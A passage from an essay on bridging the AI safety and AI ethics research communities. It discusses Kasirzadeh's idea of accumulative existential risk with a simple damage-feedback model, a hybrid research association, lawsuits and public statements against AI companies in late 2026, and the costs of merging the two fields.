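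This sort of agreement recovers very little of the knowledge lost to the separation, because it leaves people's reasons alone. Stix and Maas call it a stopgap and point out that it may break down when circumstances change, or produce a vague principle like "responsible AI" that commits nobody to anything. It may also end a conversation too early, when further argument would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's approach is slower but more likely to teach people something.

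### When ordinary harms add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) combines Bostrom's work on superintelligence with research on bias, surveillance, disinformation and jobs. It argues that the harms AI ethics researchers study could together become an existential risk. The synthesis is one philosopher's rather than a mixed team's, but it shows the kind of idea that can come from taking both fields seriously.

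Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for the familiar kind of existential risk, in which an extremely capable system does something abrupt and enormous, and humanity dies out or never recovers. "Accumulative" risk builds up from smaller disruptions. Each one weakens the institutions that would help society cope with the next, until an event that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

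The mechanism has four steps. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a wave of convincing fake videos. It then spreads through connected systems, as a trading error can spread through financial markets. Feedback amplifies it, as when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and people can no longer tell real evidence from fakes.

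A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why interaction matters. Let $D$ be the accumulated damage to a society's institutions. Each year AI causes new damage $h$, existing damage causes further damage $aD$, and people repair $rD$. If repair is faster than feedback, the damage settles at

$$D=\frac{h}{r-a}$$

With $h=2$, $r=0.10$ and no feedback, damage settles at 20. With feedback of $a=0.05$, it settles at 40, although AI causes no more new damage. Suppose a society collapses when damage reaches 50, and a war or pandemic adds 20. The society without feedback reaches 40 and survives, while the one with feedback reaches 60 and collapses. If $a$ is as large as $r$, damage keeps growing until the society collapses even without a shock.

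Someone who studied each harm separately would measure $h$ and miss $a$, so combining the two literatures is a real gain. It also suggests research that neither community could easily do alone. For instance, how quickly does trust in the courts return after a scandal over faked evidence, and does the next scandal do more damage where trust was already low? AI ethics researchers know how to study courts, and safety researchers have more practice working out how failures might combine.

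The weakest step is the last one, from serious damage to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves evaluating the critical thresholds to other work, so we can't use the argument to tell how close a society is to one. The examples of cascades in markets and power grids support the earlier steps better than this one, because markets recover and engineers restore power. A collapse would be permanent only if something destroyed the ability to repair and kept it from returning. Several sceptics in the forecasting project thought AI might cause a major collapse, but one from which humanity would recover.

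Even if that step fails, the argument could still hold for a disaster short of permanent collapse. People who don't believe in the final threshold may still want to know whether harms from AI make one another worse.

### An association for both fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose name includes both communities' concerns, as a recent example of a "hybrid" community. Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide appeared in the second volume of its conference proceedings in July 2026. The study begins on page 650, so the association is evidently attracting a good deal of work.

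So far this shows activity but not learning. A conference can accept papers from both communities while each community attends its own sessions. A better measure would be whether participants later write with people from the other community or change their methods because of something they heard. Comparing participants with similar researchers whose papers were narrowly rejected would help separate the conference's effect from the interests that led people to apply.

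### Allies and fellow researchers

Two events in November 2026 brought people together against AI companies. On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" that the suit relies on California's unfair business practices laws and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

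In 2023, critics dismissed AI company leaders' warnings about the technology's dangers as hype that served the companies. Consumer advocates are now using those warnings against the companies in court. But a plaintiff can use a warning without finding out whether it is true, because if the technology is as dangerous as the leaders say, that is a reason to stop them, and if it isn't, they may have misled the public.

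Six days later, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The centre's newsletter, "AISN #86", reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

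Safety researchers could sign because they want the race to stop, and accelerationists because they think Anthropic's warnings are a pretext for holding back its rivals. Their signatures therefore aren't 1,000 judgments that the company's models are dangerous. An alliance like this may be sensible politics. It succeeds if it changes what a company or government does, even if its members learn nothing. Shared inquiry can't succeed unless participants could discover that they were wrong, including about what brought them together.

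### What merging could cost

If the two fields shared conferences, reviewers and funders, they would probably make more of the same mistakes. In Zollman's simulations, limited communication sometimes kept a better theory from being abandoned. Concerned participants in the forecasting project said that a change of mind among alignment researchers would tell them a great deal, so an error in that group could easily spread. One precaution is to record everyone's forecasts before discussion begins, as the project did. Readers can then see how much of the final agreement comes from people influencing one another.

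If the two fields merged, researchers who work on present harms would also risk losing control of their subject. AI safety has far more philanthropic money, so its funders would have a lot of influence over which problems count as shared. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people in one community may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities.

The idea of accumulative risk could encourage this, though Kasirzadeh doesn't intend it to. Michigan's false fraud accusations were a grave injustice but did little to bring civilisation closer to collapse. A researcher who wanted safety money to study such a case would have a reason to describe it as a threat to society's resilience. If enough researchers did so, it might become difficult to get funding by arguing only that a case was unjust.

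Finally, people who value a partnership may avoid the subjects that could end it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh set aside problems on which the communities' goals may conflict, and they accept that confrontation may be better when a compromise would weaken regulation. Monitoring is a likely example. A safety researcher may want companies to keep detailed records of what people ask AI agents to do, to catch attacks early. An ethics researcher may see the same records as mass surveillance. If the two wrote a joint report and left out this disagreement to stay on good terms, a regulator reading it would not know there was a choice to make.
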